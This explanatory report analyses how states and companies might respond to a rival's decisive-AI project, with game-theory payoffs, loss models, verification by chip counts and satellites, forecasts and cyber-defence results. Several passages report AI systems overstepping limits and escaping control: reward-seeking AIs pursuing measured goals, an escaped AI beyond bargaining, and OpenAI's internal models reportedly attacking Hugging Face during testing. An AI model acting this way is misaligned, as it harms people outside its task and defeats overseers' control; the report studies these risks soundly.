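# How an outside party can respond to a rival's AI project: force, conquest, open competition, ignoring it or defence

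## The decision and the possible responses

An outside group, such as a state, a company or a smaller organisation, may learn that someone else is building an artificial intelligence (AI) powerful enough to change that group's position in the world, perhaps permanently. The group may know little about the project's progress, but it must still choose whether to try to stop the project, take it over, build its own AI, protect itself against the results, or carry on as before. Governments have faced similar choices over arms races and new weapons, but an AI, unlike a bomb, could escape its owner's control and pursue its own aims.

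In this report, the outside party is whoever is watching the AI project, and the rival is whoever runs it. The rival can be an enemy, an allied government or a friendly competitor.

### Why someone else's AI matters

The project may succeed and give its owner a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for the owner to impose its will on everyone else. The usual argument is that an AI that can do the work of scientists and engineers can also work on AI, so its owner's next system comes sooner and is better, and the lead grows. The owner can then use that lead to gain weapons, access to other people's computers, or wealth. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes an extreme version in which AIs hide, build self-replicating factories, use the output to become more intelligent, and keep developing offensive strategies until one will work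 at a level of violence their owner can accept. The essay concludes that whoever first drops all restraint probably wins.

Leaders of human organisations lose followers if their aims grow too extreme. An army, for example, depends on morale and on trust in its leaders. The owner of AIs that faithfully obey one person would not face this limit, because the AIs would not mutiny.

The holder of a large lead would also have a motive to use it. Once one group has built such an AI, others can follow, and a later AI with different aims could undo what the earlier one had arranged. To rule this out for good, the holder would have to prevent every later project. Writers on the subject call a holder who manages this a singleton, a single decision-maker that nobody can challenge. But suppressing all other projects might not be worth the effort, or might conflict with the holder's own values. And if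 AI improves gradually, several owners may stay close enough in strength to check one another. The rival's success would then look more like that of a firm with a better product.

An outside party may have reason to worry even if the rival has good intentions. Another LessWrong post, *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do roughly whatever a person can, is not necessarily good for everyone else even if it does exactly what its builders want. The post's reason is that the AGI would give an immense push to its builders' values, which other people may not share.

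The other danger is loss of control, in which the completed AI acts against the wishes of everyone, including its builder. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gave two illustrations. An AI trained to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces, and an AI that receives a reward whenever it pleases its users might fill the same space with ever larger records of reward. In both cases the AI pursues what its builders measured instead of what they intended. Alan Turing raised the worry about control in 1951, when he argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *The Hopium Wars* quotes this passage to support its claim that AGI will probably arrive before anyone has worked out how to control it.

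If the rival keeps control of its AI, the rival's gain may be the outside party's loss. If nobody keeps control, both lose, so an outside party that fears this outcome has a strong reason to want the rival's safety work to succeed.

A state mostly fears that a rival's AI would give the rival a decisive advantage. *Snowdenizing UFAI* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") names the American defence and intelligence community as a top candidate to build AGI, and cites the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb, as the model of a giant secret project. A foreign government that learned of such a programme would have to consider whether its army or its own nuclear weapons would still protect it once the work was finished.

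A company might watch a competitor's AI take over the competitor's research and then its product design, and conclude that its own market will be gone in a few years. The company has money and engineers but no army.

A small group may have more to fear from an accident. In a 2004 essay for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that could not coerce anybody, Yudkowsky considered what would happen if terrorists built an AI. He answered that well-meaning academic and corporate researchers, some with millions of dollars in venture capital, were far more likely to build one first, with the same result.

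### Why outsiders would act

One stated aim of Yudkowsky's proposal was to avoid giving people alive today a motive to fight over the AI's initial design. The AI would first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and it would act where those wishes agreed. The argument uses the example of Dennis, who thinks he ought to own the world. A bystander would like to put forward their own name instead, but the builder will reject that too. The best general advice the bystander can still give is that the builder should reject all such claims and count everyone. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know whether two projects that both accepted this advice would still find something to fight about.

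In 2012, commenters on LessWrong argued over whose values a powerful AI should serve and how outsiders might respond if they did not trust the project. Somebody has to decide whose wishes count, and one commenter was willing to exclude people whose beliefs no evidence could change. Another replied that any such rule gives people who expect to be excluded a reason to influence the project, stop it or start their own. Including everyone does not entirely remove that reason. The builders cannot know in advance what the AI will conclude that humanity wants, so an outsider who approves of the method may still fear the result. Most people would also prefer an AI that serves them alone to one that serves everybody, even when the shared AI would be far better for them than losing to a rival.

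The sceptic in that exchange thought someone could still finish an AI despite the threat of attack. One party might be strong enough to win the bombing contest and build the only AI. Another might escape attack by building in secret, and a state or alliance might threaten retaliation serious enough to deter attackers until its AI was complete. The opposing commenter proposed that each project pledge to build an AI that serves everyone and to attack only those who refuse the same pledge, which ought to draw all the projects into one alliance. But a strong outsider could strike while the alliance was still forming. It was also unclear how a state could prove that it had no secret project without inspections so thorough that they would occupy a large part of the workforce.

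This argument is based on reasoning about incentives and includes no evidence about how governments behave. Governments often tolerate an enemy's large lead in wealth or technology and hope for better times. The argument holds only if the lead is decisive and those who are behind believe it is while they can still respond.

### The responses

An explicit list of options had appeared on the same forum three years earlier, in the comments on PhilGoetz (2009), *Are you a Democrat singletonian, or a Republican singletonian?*, which asked whether Americans would vote to build a singleton. A reader called DanArmak posed a harder case, in which a foreign government or a start-up is building one, says the project is for the benefit of all mankind, refuses inspection for fear of competitors, and turns down offers of help. DanArmak's options were to stop the group by force, conquer it and use its technology,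 conquer it and open the work to the whole world, ignore it, defend it against attackers, or ignore it while trying to finish one's own project first.

DanArmak predicted that most governments and armies would choose force or conquest, and thought that anyone who preferred to compete would need a very good reason, since the winner takes all. Two replies under PhilGoetz's post count against this prediction. Vladimir_Nesov ranked someone else's AI, if it is friendly to humanity in general, below one's own but above the risk of extinction, which makes it sensible to leave some projects alone. wedrifid saw one credible alternative to attack: ignoring the group when one expects one's own AI to take off first.

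With some rearrangement the list gives five responses.

Force is coercion meant to stop, delay or deter the project while the rival stays in charge of it. Sanctions count as force, as do sabotage and military strikes, because they work by making the project slower, more expensive or impossible. A threat also counts as force, even if nobody carries it out.

Conquest means taking control of the project, or of the rival itself, so that the rival no longer decides what to build. Soldiers who wreck a laboratory and leave have used force but have not conquered it, because the rival still decides what to do next. Seizing and holding the laboratory would be conquest. Conquest can also be nonviolent, as when an investor buys the rival company over its managers' objections.

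The outside party can leave the rival's work alone and start a competing project to match or beat it. This project can be secret, public but opaque, or transparent. A secret project is one whose existence the outside party hides. A public but opaque project is known to everybody, but outsiders cannot see its methods, progress or goals. A laboratory that publishes a charter and regular announcements is still opaque if nobody can check them. A transparent project lets outsiders inspect it well enough to check its progress, safety and goals. It need not publish its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI and that would let anyone run a copy. DanArmak's version of a transparent project also invited others to join. DanArmak added later in the discussion that a project open enough to satisfy most people would be so open that there would effectively be no separate groups left.

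Ignoring a rival's AI project means knowing about it and changing nothing because of it. A laboratory can be hard at work on its own AI and still be ignoring the rival's, as long as it keeps to the schedule it had before it learned of the rival's project.

Defence reduces the harm that the rival's AI could do to the outside party, without interfering with the project. Hardening one's own networks is defence, but breaking into the rival's networks to disable its AI is force, even if a defence ministry does it. The 2009 list did not include this response. In that list, "defending" meant protecting the rival's project from other people.

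An outside party can combine these responses, and a large state probably would. It might impose sanctions, harden its networks and build its own AI, all in the same year. Agreements are a way of bargaining over these responses rather than a sixth response. For example, one side might give up force in return for the other opening its laboratory to inspectors.

### A little game theory

The value of each response depends on what the rival does. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, assigns each player a payoff for every outcome, a number that represents how much the player values it. In the game below, the outside party either holds back or uses force, and the rival either stops at a limited AI or continues to a decisive one. The numbers are invented, and each cell lists the outside party's payoff first and the rival's second.

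| | Rival stops | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside party holds back** | 8, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Outside party uses force** | 3, 1 | 4, 2 |

The outside party does best if it holds back and the rival stops, and worst if it holds back and the rival completes a decisive AI. Force can avoid part of that loss when the rival would otherwise press on, but it does damage of its own, and it is mostly wasted if the rival would have stopped anyway.

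Suppose that each side must choose without seeing the other's choice. If the outside party holds back, the rival gets 10 by pressing on and 6 by stopping. If the outside party uses force, the rival gets 2 by pressing on and 1 by stopping. Pressing on is therefore the rival's dominant response, meaning that it is at least as good as every other response whatever the other side does, and sometimes better. The outside party has no dominant response, because holding back is best if the rival stops and force is best if the rival presses on.

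The outside party may be unsure what the rival will do, perhaps because it does not know the rival's payoffs. It can then compare the expected payoff of each response, which is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. If it thinks there is a one in four chance that the rival will press on, holding back has an expected payoff of ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 0 = 6, and force has one of ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 4 = 3.25. If it thinks the chance is three in four, holding back yields 2 and force yields 3.75, so force is better. The two responses have equal expected payoffs when the probability that the rival will press on is 5/9.

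An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. In this game's only equilibrium, the outside party uses force and the rival presses on, with payoffs of 4 and 2. Both would prefer the outcome in which the outside party holds back and the rival stops, with payoffs of 8 and 6. The rival could promise to stop if the outside party holds back, but once the outside party has held back, the rival gains by breaking its word. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot bind itself to keep it. Political scientists use the same idea to explain preventive war.

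People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate despite the temptation to cheat, because a cheat loses future partners. A decisive advantage removes that penalty, because the winner no longer needs partners. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* therefore likens the situation to a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once, by a growing number of players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Whether the comparison fits is disputed.

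The deal can work with the same payoffs if the rival moves first and the outside party sees that move and can respond while force still works. If the rival continues, the outside party uses force and the rival gets 2. If the rival stops, the outside party holds back, because it gets 8 that way rather than 3, and the rival gets 6. The rival therefore stops. This doesn't work if the outside party cannot see what the rival is doing, or sees it only after the AI is complete.

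## What to estimate before choosing

In the game above, the outside party's best response changed when the probability that the rival would press on passed 5/9. A real outside party has to work out such numbers itself, mostly without inside information. It needs to estimate whether and when the project will finish, how far ahead the rival is, what the rival would do with a working AI, how likely the AI is to escape control, and how much longer each response could work.

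### A simple model

Let q be the probability that the rival completes a decisive AI, and r the probability that a completed AI escapes control. The outside party loses L if the AI works as the rival wants, and C if control is lost. Both losses are relative to a world in which nobody builds the AI, which counts as zero. If the rival completes its AI, the expected harm to the outside party is

H = rC + (1 − r)L.

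An outside party that does nothing loses H on average with probability q and otherwise loses nothing, so its expected payoff is **−qH**. Any other response is better only if its expected payoff, including any losses from the response itself, is higher than this.

If q is 0.2, r is 0.1, L is 30 and C is 100, then H is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 30 = 37, and doing nothing has a payoff of −7.4. Doubling q doubles the expected loss. The effect of r depends on the gap between C and L, which is 70 here, so each extra percentage point of r adds 0.7 to H. If the outside party thinks the rival's victory would be as bad as extinction, the gap is zero and r doesn't affect H.

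L can also be negative, because a friendly rival's AI might benefit the outside party. If L is −20 and C is still 100, H is negative when r is below one in six, and the outside party should then hope the project succeeds.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of a race between a leader and a follower, assumes much worse outcomes for the follower. If the leader's AGI works, the follower ends up with almost nothing. If the leader loses control of it, the follower also suffers the full damage of the disaster. The follower has no second strike, so waiting doesn't protect it the way it protects a country that can retaliate in a nuclear standoff. L and C are therefore both large, and doing nothing looks bad even when q is small.

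The baseline model leaves out the rival's reactions. A rival that expects an attack may hurry, work in secret or cut its safety work, and what each side knows about the other can also change how carefully both work. The model also has only two parties, so it leaves out other projects. If two independent projects each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36%, and stopping one only lowers this to 20%. Finally, the model allows only one decision, whereas a real outside party can wait, learn more and choose again.

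### What an outsider can see

Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings, cooling and electricity. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draw about 130 megawatts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) compares the power use of a site with hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city, and notes that even public satellite images show the power lines it needs. Sales records can provide further evidence of a project, because even a classified government programme will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

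Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal who owns the chips inside. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Using permits, company documents and satellite images, it located sites that hold 15% of the total. An outsider may therefore know roughly how many chips a rival has without knowing where most of them are.

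A rival could hide its project in several ways. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that sinking a data centre in the sea is possible but hard, and that disguising one as an ordinary industrial building is much easier. Off-grid power is also possible, since some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce up to a few hundred megawatts. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continues, a computation that needs 130 megawatts today will need about 12 in five years, which is close to the size that satellites can miss. Barnett and Scher (2025) say in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that outsiders can probably see a good deal while training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this may not last.

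The other main source of evidence is the rival's published models, which anyone can test, but they show what the rival could do some time ago. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. He expected the gap to grow as AI began to speed up research, because a project's leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown.

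Newer evidence fits at least the lower end of the guess. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an inside look at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three models in METR's report that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic had finished training the oldest in July, so it had kept that model internal for at least three months. On November 29 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, warned the prime minister in a letter that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them, according to a summary by Inc. Russia.

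Outsiders sometimes find out about a rival's internal models by accident. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that its models had carried out the attack during internal testing (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Satellites cannot detect algorithmic advances, which are better ways to train or run a model on the same chips. METR was confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, so an outsider who only counted chips would have missed it. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an outsider who looked only at published models would have missed it too. Apart from one jump, those models are consistent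 with an unchanged rate of progress, and the acceleration shows up clearly only when unreleased models are included. An outsider also can't easily tell what a known data centre is doing, because one that serves customers looks much like one that runs thousands of AI systems doing research.

How much an outside party sees depends on who it is. A company can read its competitor's papers and test its products. A friendly government can ask for access, but may not get it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Britain's institute would not receive the two companies' new models for testing. A hostile government has spies and hackers. Kokotajlo points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than the US Congress did. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* describes a Financial Times report, which Reuters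 could not verify, that security assessments put both companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale.

### When a project might finish

The best evidence on timing comes from METR's study, in which four researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They estimated from benchmark scores that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers still directed the work and mainly used the models as assistants.

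Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could have helped other developers speed up. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) thought the published version was missing too much. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate badly needs more and better evidence.

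Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published new forecasts for the AI Futures Project. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it, even if the humans were the best in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They reached the first forecast by several routes:

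| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

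The methods agree to within about a year and a half, but they are not independent, because they rely heavily on recent data from inside one or two companies. Some of those data are employees' guesses about their own productivity.

The forecasts have also changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed. Less than three months later, they had to explain a speed-up that even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance. They have not settled on a reason for the miss. An outside party should give weight to the new forecast but expect it to change again.

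In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns equally against plans that work only if AI arrives that soon and plans that need more time.

Other evidence suggests that full automation is further off. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that many tests over the past year found AI agents can make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify. But these tasks are narrow, and the article offers two case studies as early evidence that agents cannot yet do open-ended research.

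These findings are compatible with METR's, because an AI that cannot handle an open-ended research project may still write the code and run the experiments that let people finish one faster. The disagreement is about how far such help can go before progress has to wait for human ideas, computing power or data. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

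For any single rival, q should be lower than the headline numbers in these forecasts. The forecasts are about whichever company gets there first, which may not be the rival in question, and an AI that does excellent research doesn't by itself give its owner a decisive advantage. If the rival is far behind, q may be close to zero.

### The rival's lead and what it would do with it

A small lead lowers L, because others can catch up before the rival has turned its AI into weapons or wealth. The AI Security Institute compared models on hacking tasks and found that two recent models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. But this comparison covers only released models, so the leader's true lead is larger if it is holding back something much stronger. A lead of the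 same number of months also means more when progress is faster. At METR's estimated pace, six months brings as much progress as eleven months did before. Barnett and Scher still list how to measure a country's lead as an open research question.

Even a large lead may not be decisive against every outside party. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI will not let a country safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker would have to destroy nearly every weapon at the first attempt, using a plan it could never test. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and cut its systems off from outside networks. If Fearon is right, L is much lower for a nuclear-armed state than for a small country or a company, though such a state could still suffer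 economic decline or subversion.

The rest of L depends on what the rival wants. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a game in which one state is about to gain a decisive advantage and another does not know whether the first would abuse it. The first state sends a signal, and the second then decides whether to start a preventive conflict. If it doesn't, the first state gains the advantage and uses it as it likes. A signal is informative only if a state that planned to abuse its power would lose too much by sending it, so a speech about the benefit of all mankind should hardly change the estimate of L. Good intentions also may not last. Kokotajlo worries that even well-meaning leaders would want to keep their power, for example to avoid a trial for reckless decisions they had made while gaining it.

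### The chance that control fails

No one can reliably calculate r. Britain's institute wrote in its November letter that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be good enough for much stronger systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The July incident shows that models can already get out of a test environment, but not that a company would be unable to stop them.

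An outside party can compare rivals. A rushed project, or one in which a few dozen people decide in secret whether the AI is trustworthy, probably has a higher r than one that lets outside scientists study its models. Rushing also brings completion closer, so q and r may rise together, and an outside party that estimates them separately can underestimate the danger.

### How much time is left

The model leaves out how long each response takes to work. Buying new chips and hardening networks take time, and sanctions may take years to hurt the rival. A response that takes effect only after the rival has finished its project is useless.

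Because a rival announces its models some time after building them, an outside party has less time to respond than it would estimate from published models. Suppose it judges from those models that the rival is 14 months from finishing, but they are four months behind what the rival has in its laboratory. The rival is then really ten months from finishing, or less if progress is accelerating. If the response takes eight months, the outside party has two months to decide instead of six. That leaves little time to wait for better evidence, though waiting is often sensible.

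### False alarms and missed projects

An outside party can err by responding to a project that would never have produced a decisive AI (a false alarm) or by doing nothing while the rival finishes one (a missed project).

The loss from a false alarm is the expense and harm of the response. Hardening networks mostly costs money, and the networks stay protected against other attackers. A military strike could cause deaths, provoke retaliation and make the rival want a decisive AI when it hadn't before. The loss from missing a real project is H minus any harm that would have happened even with a response.

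In the earlier example, q was 0.2 and H was 37, so 20 out of 100 such projects would finish. Doing nothing would lead to a total harm of 20 × 37 = 740. If each response costs 10 and has an even chance of preventing the harm, responding to all 100 projects would cost 1,000, and the ten that get through would add 370 in harm, for a total of 1,370. Eighty of the 100 responses would be to false alarms. At this cost and reliability, responding is better than doing nothing only if q is above about 54%. A less costly or more reliable response would lower this threshold, and it could then be right to respond even though most alarms would be false.

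Suppose that the outside party, unsure of its estimates, uses the worst value it cannot rule out for each one. It takes 0.5 for q, 0.4 for r and 80 for L, and leaves C at 100. H becomes 88, and the expected loss from doing nothing rises from 7.4 to 44, almost six times as much. The response now looks clearly worthwhile. But the projects have not changed, and if the first estimates were accurate, 80 out of 100 responses will still be false alarms. Each worst-case estimate may be defensible alone, but multiplying them together probably overstates the expected loss, because the rival is unlikely to be at the bad end of all of them at once.

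A reasonable argument for caution is that nobody can undo a decisive defeat or an extinction. But the model already includes this in L and C, so raising q and r to be safe would count it twice.

Secrecy makes the problem worse, because the less an outside party can see, the worse the possibilities it cannot rule out. A rival could narrow the range of possibilities by opening its project to inspection. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger comes from a long period in which states are unsure how far their rivals have got, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is the danger, because competitors in a hurry take less care. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe. Even if Fearon is right that a disarming first strike is a fantasy, a government may attack if it thinks its rival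 will soon be capable of one.

Officials also have their own reasons to prefer a false alarm to a missed project. Everyone will know if they miss one, but nobody can prove that a project they stopped would have failed anyway. But missed projects are a real risk. The AI Futures Project watches the field full time, and the acceleration at Anthropic still surprised it.

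## Leaving the project alone: ignoring it or defending against it

An outside party that worries about both false alarms and missed projects may prefer a response that doesn't interfere with the rival's work. It can ignore the project or prepare for what the finished AI might do.

### Reasons to ignore a project

Ignoring a project is the best response when every other one would cost more than the harm it prevents.

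Outside parties often leave a project alone because it is unlikely to build a decisive AI (q is low). A start-up with a few hundred chips will probably never build one, even if it announces that it will, and responding to every such announcement would take up most of a government's time.

The harm may also be small even if the project succeeds. Matan Chorev, who directs research on emerging risks at the American think tank RAND, argues this in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*. He thinks the United States and China will find it harder than they hoped to turn an advantage in AI into dominance, because they will still depend on others for resources and markets. Slow adoption could also limit the harm. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects of AI to take decades, because new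 methods are slow to become useful products and people are even slower to adopt those products. A rival with the best AI would then spend years getting hospitals, factories and ministries to use it, which would give others time to respond. This argument is weaker when the rival needs nobody's cooperation, for example if it uses its AI to break into other people's networks.

A small country may think the danger is serious and still find nothing useful to do. Chorev says that no emerging power has the combination of chips, money, talent and energy that frontier AI requires, so these countries cannot compete, and few of them could hurt a great power with sanctions. Suppose one of them can spend 2 on a diplomatic campaign that lowers q from 20% to 19%. With H at 37, the campaign saves it only 0.37, so it is not worth running. But if ten such countries each run a campaign and the effects add up,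 q falls to 10%, and each country saves 3.7 for the 2 it spends. Each country can therefore be rational to ignore the project on its own, even though all ten would be better off if they all campaigned.

The outside party may gain from the rival's work, through better medicines or cheaper software, and may later copy the methods for less than it would cost to invent them. These benefits only matter if the rival's lead is too small to be decisive.

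Finally, reacting could start a race that wouldn't otherwise happen. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger says that countries in this competition act on expectations about the future, which leaves a lot of room for misunderstanding and self-induced fear. In the baseline example, if a hostile reaction makes the rival hurry, so that q rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and r from 0.1 to 0.2, the expected loss rises from 7.4 to 13.2. The reaction would have to prevent 5.8 of harm to offset that increase. This is a good argument against public threats, but hardly one against replacing old software. It is also weak if the rival is already racing somebody else.

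### Precedents for accepting a rival's rise

States have sometimes let power pass to others without a major war. The Soviet Union accepted its dissolution between 1989 and 1991. Britain, France and the Netherlands gave up their empires after the Second World War. France fought long wars in Indochina and Algeria, but many colonies became independent peacefully. Britain let the United States overtake it as the leading power. When only the United States had the atomic bomb, and later when only it had the hydrogen bomb, it did not attack the Soviet Union.

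The political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 ended in war. Historians dispute the list, but it suggests that peaceful outcomes are not typical.

The peaceful cases also differ from an AI project in important ways. Britain lost its position over decades to a friendly country with similar institutions, so L was small. The European empires lost colonies that had become too expensive to hold, while the home countries stayed safe. Soviet leaders faced a failing economy and independence movements inside their own borders rather than a rival's new weapon. Russia also kept the nuclear arsenal, so nobody could impose terms on it by force. The United States could tolerate a Soviet bomb because it still had its own, so it lost its lead but did not fall behind.

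None of these cases is a close precedent, because none involves a state that expected a permanent and almost total loss, had the means to prevent it, and chose to wait. They still count against DanArmak's prediction that most governments would choose force or conquest, since even governments with large armies have accepted decline when they expected to survive it. An outside party that expects to survive the rival's success, perhaps because the rival is friendly or slow, is in a similar position.

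### What waiting can cost

Ignoring the project can be reasonable today but not next year, when it may be too late to do anything else. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage* (2026) argues that committing too late rules out options, just as committing too early does. A country that starts its own project after the rival has pulled ahead may never catch up. It can also become too late to use force. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that a side that reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) before anyone attacks it could then prevent the attack.

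Whether to wait depends on how likely the response is to still work later. Suppose the project has a 70% chance of succeeding (q = 0.7) and would then cause a harm of 37, which a response costing 10 has an even chance of preventing. Responding immediately saves 0.7 × 18.5 − 10 = 2.95 on average. Waiting until it is clear whether the project will succeed avoids spending 10 on false alarms, so it saves 0.7 × (18.5 − 10) = 5.95 on average if the response still works by then. If the chance of this is s, and the outside party spends nothing when it is too late, waiting saves 5.95s. Waiting is therefore better if s is above about 50%.

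When q is 0.2, responding immediately loses 6.3 on average, so waiting is right even if s is low. An outside party that believes q is low should therefore hold off on expensive responses, but keep checking whether q has risen and how much time each response would need. It should also assume s is lower than it looks, because published models lag behind internal ones.

Deciding when to start is easier for defensive measures that cost little and take a long time. Replacing an insecure payment system, for example, may take three years, and if work starts late, the old system may still be in place when the rival finishes. Starting early wastes little and may do no harm even if the rival fails.

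### The payoff of defence

Let d be the cost of defence, and e the share of L that it prevents. If the rival completes its AI and keeps control of it, which has probability q(1 − r), the outside party loses (1 − e)L instead of L. If control is lost, which has probability qr, it still loses C. It pays d in every case. The payoff of defence is therefore

**−d − q[rC + (1 − r)(1 − e)L].**

Subtracting the payoff of ignoring, −q[rC + (1 − r)L], leaves q(1 − r)eL − d. Defence is better than ignoring when

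**q(1 − r)eL > d.**

In the baseline example, with q at 0.2, r at 0.1 and L at 30, a defence that prevents half of L is worth up to 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 30 = 2.7. If it costs 1, the outside party's payoff improves from −7.4 to −5.7.

Many defences also protect against other attackers, so their net cost may be much lower than their price. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, puts the cost of malicious cyber activity to British organisations at almost $20 billion a year, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Chefe da NCSC do Reino Unido afirma que o país enfrentará ataques*. If a measure prevents enough of these losses to pay for itself, its net cost, d, is zero or negative, and it is worthwhile even for someone who thinks the rival's project has no chance of succeeding.

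Defence also works against several projects at once. Stopping one project leaves the others running, but a hardened power grid is better protected against whichever project finishes.

The main uncertainty is e, the share of a decisive AI's harm that a country could prevent. Nobody has measured it, and it may fall as the rival's AI improves.

### Why defence may do nothing if control is lost

The term qrC is the same in both payoffs, so even a free and perfect defence against the rival would leave the outside party with an expected loss of 2. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the expected loss from ignoring the project from 7.4 to 13, but it reduces the most that this defence can save from 5.4 to 3, so the outside party has less reason to adopt it despite the greater danger.

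Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) also treat the two dangers separately in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*. They want governments to assess what hostile states could do with the most advanced AI and, separately, what might happen if people lost control of a very capable model.

Much of a country's protection against a rival depends on the rival's own decisions. A government with cities to lose will hesitate to attack a nuclear power, and may settle for less than it could take. An escaped AI may have no territory to lose. It might run on computers in many countries, including the defender's, and nobody would know its goals or whether it would keep a bargain. Partial protection may also be worth less against it. Securing half of a country's networks might halve the damage from a rival's cyberattack, but it wouldn't help if an escaped AI made the planet uninhabitable.

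Some measures could still help in both cases. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue that only other systems' ability to enforce agreed rules will limit an AI at large, and that this ability depends on the security of the underlying computers. If defence prevents a share f of C, its payoff improves by qrfC. When f is 0.1, the improvement is 0.2 in the baseline example, and 1 if r is 0.5.

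There is little evidence about how large f could be. RAND's *Infinite Potential* draws on 26 scenario games, held between June 2025 and February 2026, in which players had to respond to crises after AI had outpaced governance. Players gave their views on which capabilities and crisis plans they would need. Those views can reveal gaps in planning, but they cannot show that the plans would work against a real AI. Lowering r would be a more reliable protection, but it requires changing how the rival builds its AI, which defence doesn't do.

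### Whether cyber defence can keep up

The best current evidence on e comes from hacking. On December 1, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulation of a fictional research company's network. Unlike earlier tests of this kind, Zero Energy had no planted route to the target, so a model had to find its own. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

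Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The first model to complete an easier, weakly defended network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, did so only in April, and AISI recorded success in three of its ten attempts.

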